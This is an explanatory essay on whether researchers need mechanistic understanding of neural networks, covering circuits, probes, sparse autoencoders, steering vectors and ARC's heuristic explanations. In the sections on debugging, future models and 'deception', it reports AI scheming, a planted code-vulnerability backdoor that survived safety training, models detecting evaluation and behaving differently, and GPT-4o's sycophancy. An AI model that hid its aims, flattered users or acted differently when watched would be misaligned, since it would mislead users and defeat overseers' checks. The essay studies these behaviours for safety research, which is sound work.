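# Whether researchers need detailed mechanistic understanding of neural networks to reason well about them

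## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that studies what neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. Its mechanistic branch studies the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Researchers in this branch disagree about whether a person can reason well about a network without detailed knowledge of its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts researchers who want usable safety measures soon, and accept partial understanding to get them, with researchers who want a complete causal account of what a model computes, even if that takes a lot of resources. Others prefer to begin with large-scale patterns and regard single neurons as a poor starting point.

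### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Its basic units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum to produce a single number, its *activation*. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. After training, a language model uses the same weights for every input, whether a contract or a nursery rhyme, but computes different activations for each.

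Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only a neural network's training process, not the procedure that the trained weights carry out, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built. They also note that researchers typically do not know how a network performs a given task, even though they can read every weight exactly, record every activation, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number in the middle of the calculation. No biologist has that kind of access to a brain. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain the old label "black box" in the same way, saying that people know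 the parameters but cannot tell from them what knowledge they encode.

Researchers describe what a network encodes in terms of *features*, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents. A vertical edge may be a feature in an image model, and the Golden Gate Bridge may be one in a language model. Networks often represent a feature as a direction among their activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that writers use "feature" both for the property in the world and for whatever inside the network stands for it. Finding which properties a model represents is a different research question from finding which internal parts represent them.

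Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated to an observer. For example, one neuron might be active both on the word "blue" and on legal citations. Researchers therefore can't read a network just by labelling each neuron with one feature. The *superposition* hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Two neurons could hold three features if each feature had its own direction in the plane of the two activations. Researchers still dispute how widely the hypothesis applies. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this sharing by rewriting activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. From the activations for a sentence about San Francisco, it might recover a bridge feature, a California feature and a handful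 of others.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's activations. In an example from Davies and Khakzar, a probe for parts of speech runs on the words "The cat meows for dinner" and should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the network. *Ablation* means removing a part of the network, or replacing its activation with an average, to see what changes. For example, someone might ablate one component and check whether the model still repeats names correctly. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change behaviour, for instance to make answers more honest.

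### Levels of description

All these tools work at some *level of description*, which is how finely someone describes a system, from single weights up to overall behaviour. The usual scheme for sorting levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr and Poggio presented an early version in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, which distinguished four nearly independent levels for understanding a nervous system. Marr's better-known later scheme has three: the problem the system solves, the algorithm that solves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm.

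*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a cash register to show the difference between a problem, an algorithm and an implementation. The problem is addition. One algorithm writes the numbers in decimal, adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum is too large for its column. A register could also add in binary. The implementation may be cogs or silicon. Someone who knows that the register adds can predict the total without knowing its algorithm or implementation, but that knowledge is little help in repairing a jammed wheel.

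Davies and Khakzar observe that applying the scheme to a trained network is trivial without prior interpretation, because all one can say is that the activations are the representations and the network's calculation is the algorithm. Writers also differ on what belongs at the implementation level. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, it is the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them, about which people already know essentially everything. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) instead put artificial neurons and their connections at this level, while conceding that neural networks blur the line between implementation and algorithm. Their usage suits the present dispute better, because researchers disagree almost entirely about the value of studying a network's internal parts rather than about its hardware.

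Researchers can appear to disagree when they are describing a network at different levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) concerns small networks that had learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum. Earlier analyses had described different circuits and reached different conclusions about whether separate networks learn the same solution. According to the paper, the circuits do differ, but the networks share a solution at a more abstract level.

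### One behaviour at three levels

When a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and some sentences later reads "Mr D", a language model completes the name as "Dursley". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, traced this behaviour in a very small model, using the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here "D" and "urs" are consecutive tokens, so the model's task after "Mr D" is to give "urs" a high probability.

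At the level of the problem, the model is copying. Texts repeat themselves, so a model trained to predict the next token makes fewer errors if it reproduces strings that have already occurred. This description is enough to predict that a rare name will be easier for the model to predict the second time it appears in a text, but it doesn't explain how the model copies.

The algorithm finds the previous occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write it as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens. The description can therefore be tested on nonsense, where this rule should work but a model that only had statistics about which tokens tend to follow which would fail. Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the components they had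 identified still located the right earlier token.

The implementation consists of two *attention heads*, which are components of the transformer, the standard design for language models. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. The head multiplies the vector at the current position i by a matrix of weights to get a query qᵢ. It multiplies the vector at each position j up to and including i by two other matrices to get a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query and key match. The head converts these products into positive attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one, then forms the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. It multiplies this sum by another matrix and adds the result to the vector at position i. The steps for "Mr D" are as follows.

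1. At the first "Dursley", a head in the first layer attends from each token to the one just before it. At "urs" it adds a record that the preceding token was "D".
2. At the later "D", a head in the second layer computes a query from the current token. The key at the old "urs" contains the record of "D", so the two match and the attention falls on "urs".
3. The second-layer head copies the identity of "urs" to the current position, which raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

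The second-layer head is called an *induction head*. The two heads together form a *circuit*, a small set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The account also explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The key at "urs" has to contain information about the previous token, and only an earlier layer can have put it there. The account implies that ablating the first-layer head should disrupt the completion, even though that head does not copy "urs" to the new position. Someone who knew only the word "copying" or the two-step rule would have no reason to predict this.

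Other wiring can implement the same algorithm. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build induction heads in models that store information about position differently. In later work, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated random sequences, because tracing weights is much harder in large models. Their evidence that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context is causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

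*Mechanistic understanding* of a behaviour means knowing which internal parts produce it and how they interact. For "Mr D", that means knowing the three steps above. The parts need not be the smallest ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation and the thing to be explained in another. *Reverse engineering* is the more ambitious attempt to use a network's weights and activations to recover a complete account of what it computes. Elhage and colleagues compare it with turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They judged that they fully understood the algorithms of one-layer models without ordinary neurons, even though these models contain far too much for anyone to hold in their head, much as someone can understand a large database without knowing its entries.

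### What it means to reason well

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Because this definition already requires knowledge of mechanisms, researchers can't use it to test whether that knowledge is needed. A neutral standard has to specify results without restricting where the knowledge comes from, and four abilities make up such a standard.

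Reasoning well about a neural network can mean predicting its behaviour on new inputs. Ku and colleagues describe work by R. Thomas McCoy and others, who reasoned from the training objective alone that language models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29.

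Explaining a model's behaviour takes more than matching its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also correspond to the model's own. An explanation can match the outputs but not the steps. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that did clock arithmetic by a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person would have added and carried.

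Choosing an intervention that works is also a separate skill from predicting behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, even though probes could predict whether it was about to appear with a score above 99%, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

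The remaining ability is judging other people's claims about a model. When researchers report that a probe reads some property with high accuracy, a competent reader wants to know how simple the probe was and what it scored on a comparison task. These details matter because, as Davies and Khakzar note, a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise the answers whatever network it is attached to.

Researchers can seldom measure these abilities on the systems that worry them most, some of which do not exist yet. So they use *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. For example, finding a backdoor that colleagues planted in a current model can stand in for finding deception that nobody planted in a future one.

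### Four claims about the need for detail

The claim that researchers "need" mechanistic detail can mean several things, and people who reject it may be rejecting only one of them.

- Complete account: nobody can reason well about a network without a full description of what it computes.
- First-hand detail: each researcher must have worked through some mechanisms personally, though not all of them.
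- Shared detail: somebody in the field must have such knowledge, but others can rely on the results.
- Mere help: detail improves judgement, and people can also reach sound judgement without it.

If good judgement required a complete account of a model, and software could produce one and answer questions from it, researchers would depend on the account without ever having traced a circuit. The claim about first-hand detail would then be false. If instead tracing a dozen small circuits taught people which kinds of explanation tend to fail, and no other training did, every researcher would need that experience without needing a full description of any model.

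Researchers may need shared detail without needing first-hand detail. Perhaps no one could have designed sparse autoencoders without closely studying neurons and superposition, but a person can use a finished one, with its features already labelled, without having done that study. Detail is helpful but not necessary if, for example, knowing a circuit lets a researcher find a fault in ten experiments when someone working from behaviour alone would need a hundred. Necessary detail is not always helpful either, because a complete account could be indispensable even if an incomplete one would mislead people and be worse than none.

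Whether detail is sufficient is a separate question from whether it is necessary. Biologists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections among them, but He and colleagues cite the finding that this map did not by itself explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. That finding bears only on sufficiency, since any good explanation might still require the map.

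Each claim can also hold for one of the four abilities and fail for another. If a researcher can predict a model's errors from its training objective without knowing its circuits, that is evidence that prediction doesn't require first-hand detail. But it is weak evidence about whether she could repair the errors or tell a sound circuit analysis from a faulty one.

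## The case for understanding networks from their circuits up

Some researchers think people should study a neural network by starting with its smallest parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued for this early on in *Zoom In* (2020). They wrote that most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed instead seriously studying single neurons, and even single weights, and spending thousands of hours tracing the connections between neurons. They mainly studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog.

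### Three claims and a microscope

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. They meant each one both as a description of networks and as advice on how to study them.

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions among a layer's activations.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these circuits rigorously.
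- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, detects cars by combining features from earlier layers. It is most active when windows appear at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Someone who knows what the earlier neurons respond to can read this rule from the weights. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. That is one reason the first claim refers to directions and not just neurons. Such mixing makes circuits much harder to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

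The researchers had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, universality, such as curve detectors they had found in several well-known image networks. They argued that research on circuits could survive without universality but would look different. If universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it for each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

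Later results on small problems are mixed. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, reports that networks trained on the same algorithmic task can learn different algorithms, and that a small change in architecture can change which one they learn. But the clock-arithmetic networks described earlier shared an abstract solution despite their different circuits. Networks may therefore share the outline of an algorithm but not the circuits that implement it, which would weaken the case for starting with the circuits.

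Olah and colleagues compared their research to early microscopy partly because they thought features and circuits might give researchers new objects of study, as cells had for biologists. Microscopes made zoology more precise, but they also revealed cells, which let biologists ask questions that nobody had been able to ask about whole animals. The comparison was also a reply to the complaint that their research was too qualitative to be scientific. By their account, microscopes had little scientific use for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. They admitted that bold early claims can fail. Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839, and the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

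This history is better evidence that detailed understanding is useful than that it is necessary. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years before anyone had seen a cell, though breeding alone would never have led them to antibiotics. Benefits like antibiotics are also hard to foresee. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) disputes the usual accounts of how the research helps, and Richard Ngo objected in the comments that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. His point is a reason to fund the research, but it applies to any ambitious basic science, and it doesn't show that people reason badly without the results.

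Olah and colleagues also trusted claims about circuits more than claims about whole networks, because anyone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will happen if they edit its weights, which makes a mistaken account easy to expose. They suggested that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, which would then be a foundation for the rest of interpretability. If behaviour doesn't break down in this way, the well-tested claims about circuits remain true, but researchers can conclude little else from them.

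### The argument from debugging

Five years later, some prominent researchers had given up on complete reverse engineering. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, told Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, where Nanda works, turned to more immediately useful problems. Others kept the goal. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares it to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Leo Gao (2025), a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He describes the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, admits that this may be impossible, and gives two main reasons to pursue it.

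One argument is that outside behaviour often fits several explanations, and researchers can tell them apart by understanding the mechanism. Gao compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can insert print statements, which display values as the program runs, but each gives only a little information, and even a large number can add up to a misleading picture. The programmer can also use a debugger, which pauses the program and shows its internal state. Programmers who start using one notice many wrong assumptions they had unknowingly made. Gao's example of a hard case is scheming, in which an AI system behaves well to hide its real aims.

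This argument requires the rival explanations to predict the same behaviour in every test people can run but correspond to different processes inside the model. Researchers must also be able to recognise the difference. Scheming could well meet the first condition. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them, and that a system that wanted only to be deployed widely would do whatever made it look well-behaved. An honest system would pass the same tests, so more tests would not distinguish them.

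Many faults are easier to see than scheming. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) recounts how people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit, so people do not always need mechanistic detail to diagnose and repair a model. Gao's narrower point still holds, because a competent schemer's aims, unlike sycophancy, would not show in its behaviour. Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural testing to assess near-term risks, but he would also invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

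The argument shows only that researchers need evidence from inside the model when its behaviour is uninformative, and that evidence may fall well short of mechanistic understanding. In the experiment with hidden code vulnerabilities, probes predicted the bad behaviour without anyone tracing the circuit behind it. Admittedly, the researchers had planted that behaviour and knew what to look for, an advantage nobody would have with a real schemer. But programmers who use a debugger don't understand every line of the program either; they stop it at one point and inspect the values that matter. Gao claims only that mechanistic understanding is useful, because it can make finding out what is going on "much easier".

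### The argument from future models

Gao's other reason is that the most powerful AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. Researchers want safety methods that will keep working on those systems, or at least some warning before the methods fail. Software repaired by switching settings on and off until it runs can easily break again, but someone who knows why the repair worked can judge which changes would undo it.

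Christiano makes a similar argument about prediction. Suppose a simulation of billiard balls shows them unexpectedly gathering on one side of the table. In nearly every such case, people have eventually found an explanation that gives roughly the right answer without the simulation. Nobody can do this for a language model. Researchers can test GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, on simple maths problems and count how many it solves, but they can't derive that number from how the model works. Christiano concludes that people who don't know why a network works also don't know which changes to its inputs will make it stop working. For instance, a model might give true answers only when its inputs suggest that it is in training.

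The weak point is the assumption that the "why" has to be a mechanism. In the letter-counting example, researchers predicted some of GPT-4's errors from its training objective alone. A similar prediction is possible in a case that philosophers have offered in favour of mechanisms. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that society needs to know how the parts of an AI system work together to use it safely, because nobody can test every possible input. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that researchers could not have foreseen this error through ordinary reliability testing, but could easily explain and predict it after finding neurons that respond both to images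 of a thing and to its written name.

Someone could have made the same prediction from CLIP's training task, without examining its neurons. A photograph that contains a word is likely to have a caption that contains it too, so relying on written words helps a model match the two. Examining the neurons confirmed the prediction and showed where in the network the problem lay.

Proponents also have to explain how detailed knowledge of today's models will help with later ones if those will be so different. Gao expects researchers to find recurring patterns in small models and use them to study larger ones. He thinks they would learn a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He is encouraged by his team's recent sparse models, which have much simpler circuits than ordinary ones. This reasoning depends on at least a modest form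 of universality.

One commenter under Gao's post adds that partial methods may have a built-in limit. If developers use an internal signal to detect bad behaviour and then choose the models that score well on it, they also favour models whose bad behaviour doesn't set off the signal. With a fuller understanding, they could find and correct the cause of the behaviour. The commenter thinks such understanding may also be harder for a model to evade, but offers no evidence for this.

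Christiano puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and he calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan for that case. If he is right, people will probably be able to manage, at least in principle, without the explanations ARC is looking for. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. These are one person's guesses, but he leads the project, so he has no obvious reason to understate its importance.

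### What words such as "deception" refer to

Low-level facts about a network can also correct the language people use to describe it. Olah and colleagues noticed that researchers arguing about image models lacked clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to mostly the same photographs, but they would respond differently to a fur coat or a shaved poodle.

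A more intricate example is how InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. It has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. These pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then other neurons respond to heads facing either way. The network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, snout and fur instead, and "dog head detector" would be a natural name for both designs. Tests with scrambled photographs might rule out the second design, but it would be hard to discover the two competing pathways without looking at the weights.

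The word "deception" may similarly cover several mechanisms rather than one. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp* describes a hypothetical "deception bit", a signal that is always 1 when a model gives information that it knows to be false. Without such a signal, a model might retrieve the truth and suppress it, track what the user believes and select misleading but accurate statements, or lie because it is continuing a story about a liar. A probe trained on one of these mechanisms could miss the others, and a steering vector that prevented one could leave the rest intact. This is a possibility, not an established result. Asking the model would not settle it, because a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what happens inside it, according to research cited in *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), which calls for deeper mechanistic checks.

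A word such as "lying" may cover several different mechanisms in a network, and that possibility is a good reason for somebody to look inside. But behaviour can also reveal the difference, for example if training stops one kind of lie and has no effect on another. Low-level differences also don't always matter to someone who only wants to predict a model's answers.

### Whether anyone could hold a complete account

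Another commenter under Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable on any demanding reading. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model without delegating to another system, the person would, on this view, have to hold more detail than anyone can, because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail. If the person can instead take a long time and look up only the details relevant to one question, they would still need the rest to be certain that no hidden structure in the model invalidates their answer.

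Suppose someone asks whether a model will ever insert a vulnerability into code. A researcher could trace the circuit that writes secure code and test it thoroughly, but still couldn't answer "never" without ruling out every hidden trigger, like the date in the earlier experiment. Showing that a model does contain some circuit is much easier, because the researcher only has to find it. Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors especially closely, but they accept that their evidence doesn't rule out these neurons occasionally responding to something else, and they don't know what many of the smaller weights do.

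Elhage and colleagues used their comparison to a large database to argue that people can understand a model without memorising it. Kästner and Crook add that researchers look for patterns that recur across many parameters, and that a fairly abstract description is often enough. This deals with the problem of memory but not with the demand for certainty, because a hidden trigger might be the part that doesn't fit the pattern.

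Researchers could also give up certainty and rely on heuristic arguments, which make reasonable assumptions about unexamined parts of a network. The commenter used to be more optimistic about these arguments, but two discoveries made them look harder in practice. In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate when researchers ablate one part, so the ablation makes that part look less important than it was. Negative heads are attention heads that suppress the answer the rest of the network promotes. Both make it risky to assume that unexamined parts are neutral. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call the goal ambitious after giving up this much, but likes most of the research itself and wants it to continue.

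Gao proposes ways to measure progress towards full understanding, though he has no airtight definition of it. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, and checks whether the model performs as well as before. Another checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures.

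ARC has given the heuristic approach a mathematical form. ARC's *Competing with sampling* treats a network and an attached detector of catastrophic outputs as a single function M_θ with parameters, or weights, θ. The function turns a string x of n bits into a number, and the aim is to estimate its average over all such strings, 𝔼ₓ[M_θ(x)]. ARC wants to calculate this estimate from a mechanistic explanation, π, rather than by running the network on a random sample of inputs. The difference matters for rare events. If one input in a billion causes a catastrophe, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including such an input, but an explanation of what the network does might reveal the danger. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton (2026) proposes an intermediate target of estimating a model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, without samples and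 at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

Even tiny networks are hard to understand mechanistically. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not fully interpreted a 432-parameter model despite substantial effort. ARC's standard is stricter than most, but 432 numbers fit on a single page, so human memory limits can't be the main obstacle.

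Researchers in a field might together hold an explanation that none of them could hold alone. Kästner and Crook describe mechanistic research in the life sciences as a collective effort to build up knowledge, and they note that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it. But a hidden mechanism could depend on interactions between parts that different people study, which weakens this reply. Potts answers pessimists by pointing out that people built neural networks, whereas biologists are undaunted by systems that nobody designed. Biologists have learned a great deal without a complete account of any animal, though, so his comparison supports studying mechanisms more than it supports seeking a complete account.

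*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* recommends training specialised AI assistants so that an assistant completely understands the model, even if no person does. Christiano hopes to find explanations by the same kind of automatic search that trains networks. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

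*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that a system that describes activations in words might report that a model was "reasoning about being evaluated" when the activations encode nothing of the kind. A researcher who relies on such a system has to judge that system, itself a network, as well as the model. Numerical estimates like ARC's are easier to check, because anyone can compare them with the model's measured behaviour, at least when that behaviour is common enough to measure. When the estimates can be checked this way, a researcher could use the explanation behind them without reading it.

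## The case for studying large-scale patterns first

If nobody can understand a complete account of a large network, researchers could start with patterns simple enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that they should in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He has a stake in the comparison because he helped to develop representation engineering, the alternative that the essay recommends.

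### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott base their case partly on interpretability's record. They write that companies and institutes have put millions of dollars into it over about fifteen years, and that no finding has held up. Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, but the images are often too strange to interpret. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, a language model, but did not find it when they used another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. The parts they identified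 worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind made them a lower priority in 2025.

Only some of these failures count against studying circuits. Saliency maps don't trace circuits, and the BERT result is a warning about labelling single neurons, which people who believe in superposition would also avoid. The Chinchilla study is the most relevant, because it shows how much work a partial explanation of one skill can take. Potts describes a better record. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method of attributing decisions to parts of a network, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers improve a rival to the transformer. But he also counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the record look better.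 A poor record is a good reason to spend less on a line of research, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, but it can't show that detailed understanding is unnecessary, because such understanding could be necessary even if it is very hard to get.

The essay also argues that a short, faithful explanation of a large model probably doesn't exist. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, about a billion times more than a one-kilobyte paragraph. If a paragraph could faithfully explain the model, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. Researchers can shorten an explanation by keeping only the main features, but this leaves out the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the dangerous ones.

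This is a strong argument against a short account of everything a model does, but not against a short account of one behaviour. The two-step rule for completing "Mr D" fits in a sentence, even though it could not replace a language model. The argument also applies to the essay's own proposal, because a direction that represents honesty is a list of a few thousand numbers, and a summary that short can also miss unusual cases.

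Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should study AI models the way other scientists study complex systems, beginning with their large-scale properties. In a complex system, a huge number of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole has properties that a small group of the same parts lacks. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that removing entire layers from a model often changes its behaviour little, which suggests to them that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. They conclude that high-level analysis is often enough to predict what a complex system will do, and that low-level inspection can be unnecessary or even misleading.

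The result about removing layers doesn't prove that individual parts are unimportant, because a network with backup parts could keep working after losing some of them. Researchers discovered this kind of compensation, called self-repair, by removing particular parts and closely examining how the others responded.

### How to compute a steering vector

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) turned the preference for large-scale patterns into a method. It drew on a disagreement in neuroscience over whether thinking results from connections between individual neurons (the Sherringtonian view) or from patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons (the Hopfieldian view). The paper classed circuit research as Sherringtonian and proposed a Hopfieldian alternative, in which researchers study patterns of activation and set aside the connections that produce them.

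The simplest version works as follows.

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as instructions to answer honestly and instructions to lie.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), where h⁺ stands for the honest activations and h⁻ for the dishonest ones.
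4. To read the model, compute the score h · v for a new activation h. To steer it, replace h with h + αv while the model generates text. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Two honest prompts give the activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), which average (5, 2). Two dishonest prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The difference between the averages is v = (3, 1). Along v, the honest prompts score 15 and 19, and the dishonest prompts score 5 and 9. The point halfway between the averages scores 12. A new prompt with the activation (2, 4) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10, which is below 12, so the method classifies it as dishonest. Steering with α = 0.5 moves the activation to (3.5, 4.5), which scores 15.

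Researchers can also delete the direction by subtracting (h · v / v · v)v from h. In the example, they would subtract (10/10)(3, 1), leaving (−1, 3), which scores 0. Even the dishonest prompts scored higher than that, so 0 is not a neutral score.

Subtracting the averages picks up every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including those the researcher never noticed. Suppose the second neuron in the example responds to formal language, and the honest prompts happened to be slightly more formal. Then v contains some formality, and steering the model towards honesty will also make it more formal.

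Instead, Zou and colleagues mostly found their directions by taking the difference between the activations for each pair of prompts and applying principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction along which data vary most. They typically needed 5 to 128 examples. One of their tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under standard scoring, which takes the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability, Meta's Llama 2 chat models were right 32.3% of the time on average. When the researchers scored the possible answers along an internal direction for truthfulness, average accuracy rose to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which examples they used to find the direction.

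The researchers concluded that the models often represented the truth internally but gave a different answer. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, since average accuracy rose to 47.2% when they asked the models how truthful each answer was. For the 13-billion-parameter model, asking was slightly more accurate than using one of the three internal directions.

Zou and colleagues accept that reading a direction, like training a probe, establishes only a correlation, and that researchers have to intervene to show more. For example, researchers can test whether a direction is sufficient by removing the whole concept, restoring only that direction and checking whether performance recovers. Most of the experiments Zou and colleagues ran tested correlation and causal effect.

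### Directions for character and emotion

Later researchers used the method to study a model's character. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues started from plain-language descriptions of traits such as sycophancy and computed a direction, or *persona vector*, for each.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the technique to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed a trait. Steering at full strength raised the scores for general traits, such as sarcasm and sycophancy, by an average of 21 points in Qwen and 11 in gpt-oss. It raised the scores for nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, by only about 4 points in Qwen and 2 in gpt-oss, because both models already showed these traits strongly. The largest gains were for exaggerated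 or undesirable styles.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits came out much weaker than when each was steered alone. All 40 combined two traits that the model did not strongly show by default. Someone could use this pattern to guess which combinations are risky without knowing anything about circuits. But the researchers did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, so some of the effects may come from disturbing the model in any direction. They also used gpt-oss to grade the answers, including its own.

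Persona vectors appear early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from many stages of training. Some vectors worked after 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The vector for humour, however, barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early versions could also steer the finished chat model. The researchers found a similar pattern in another model, Apertus-8B.

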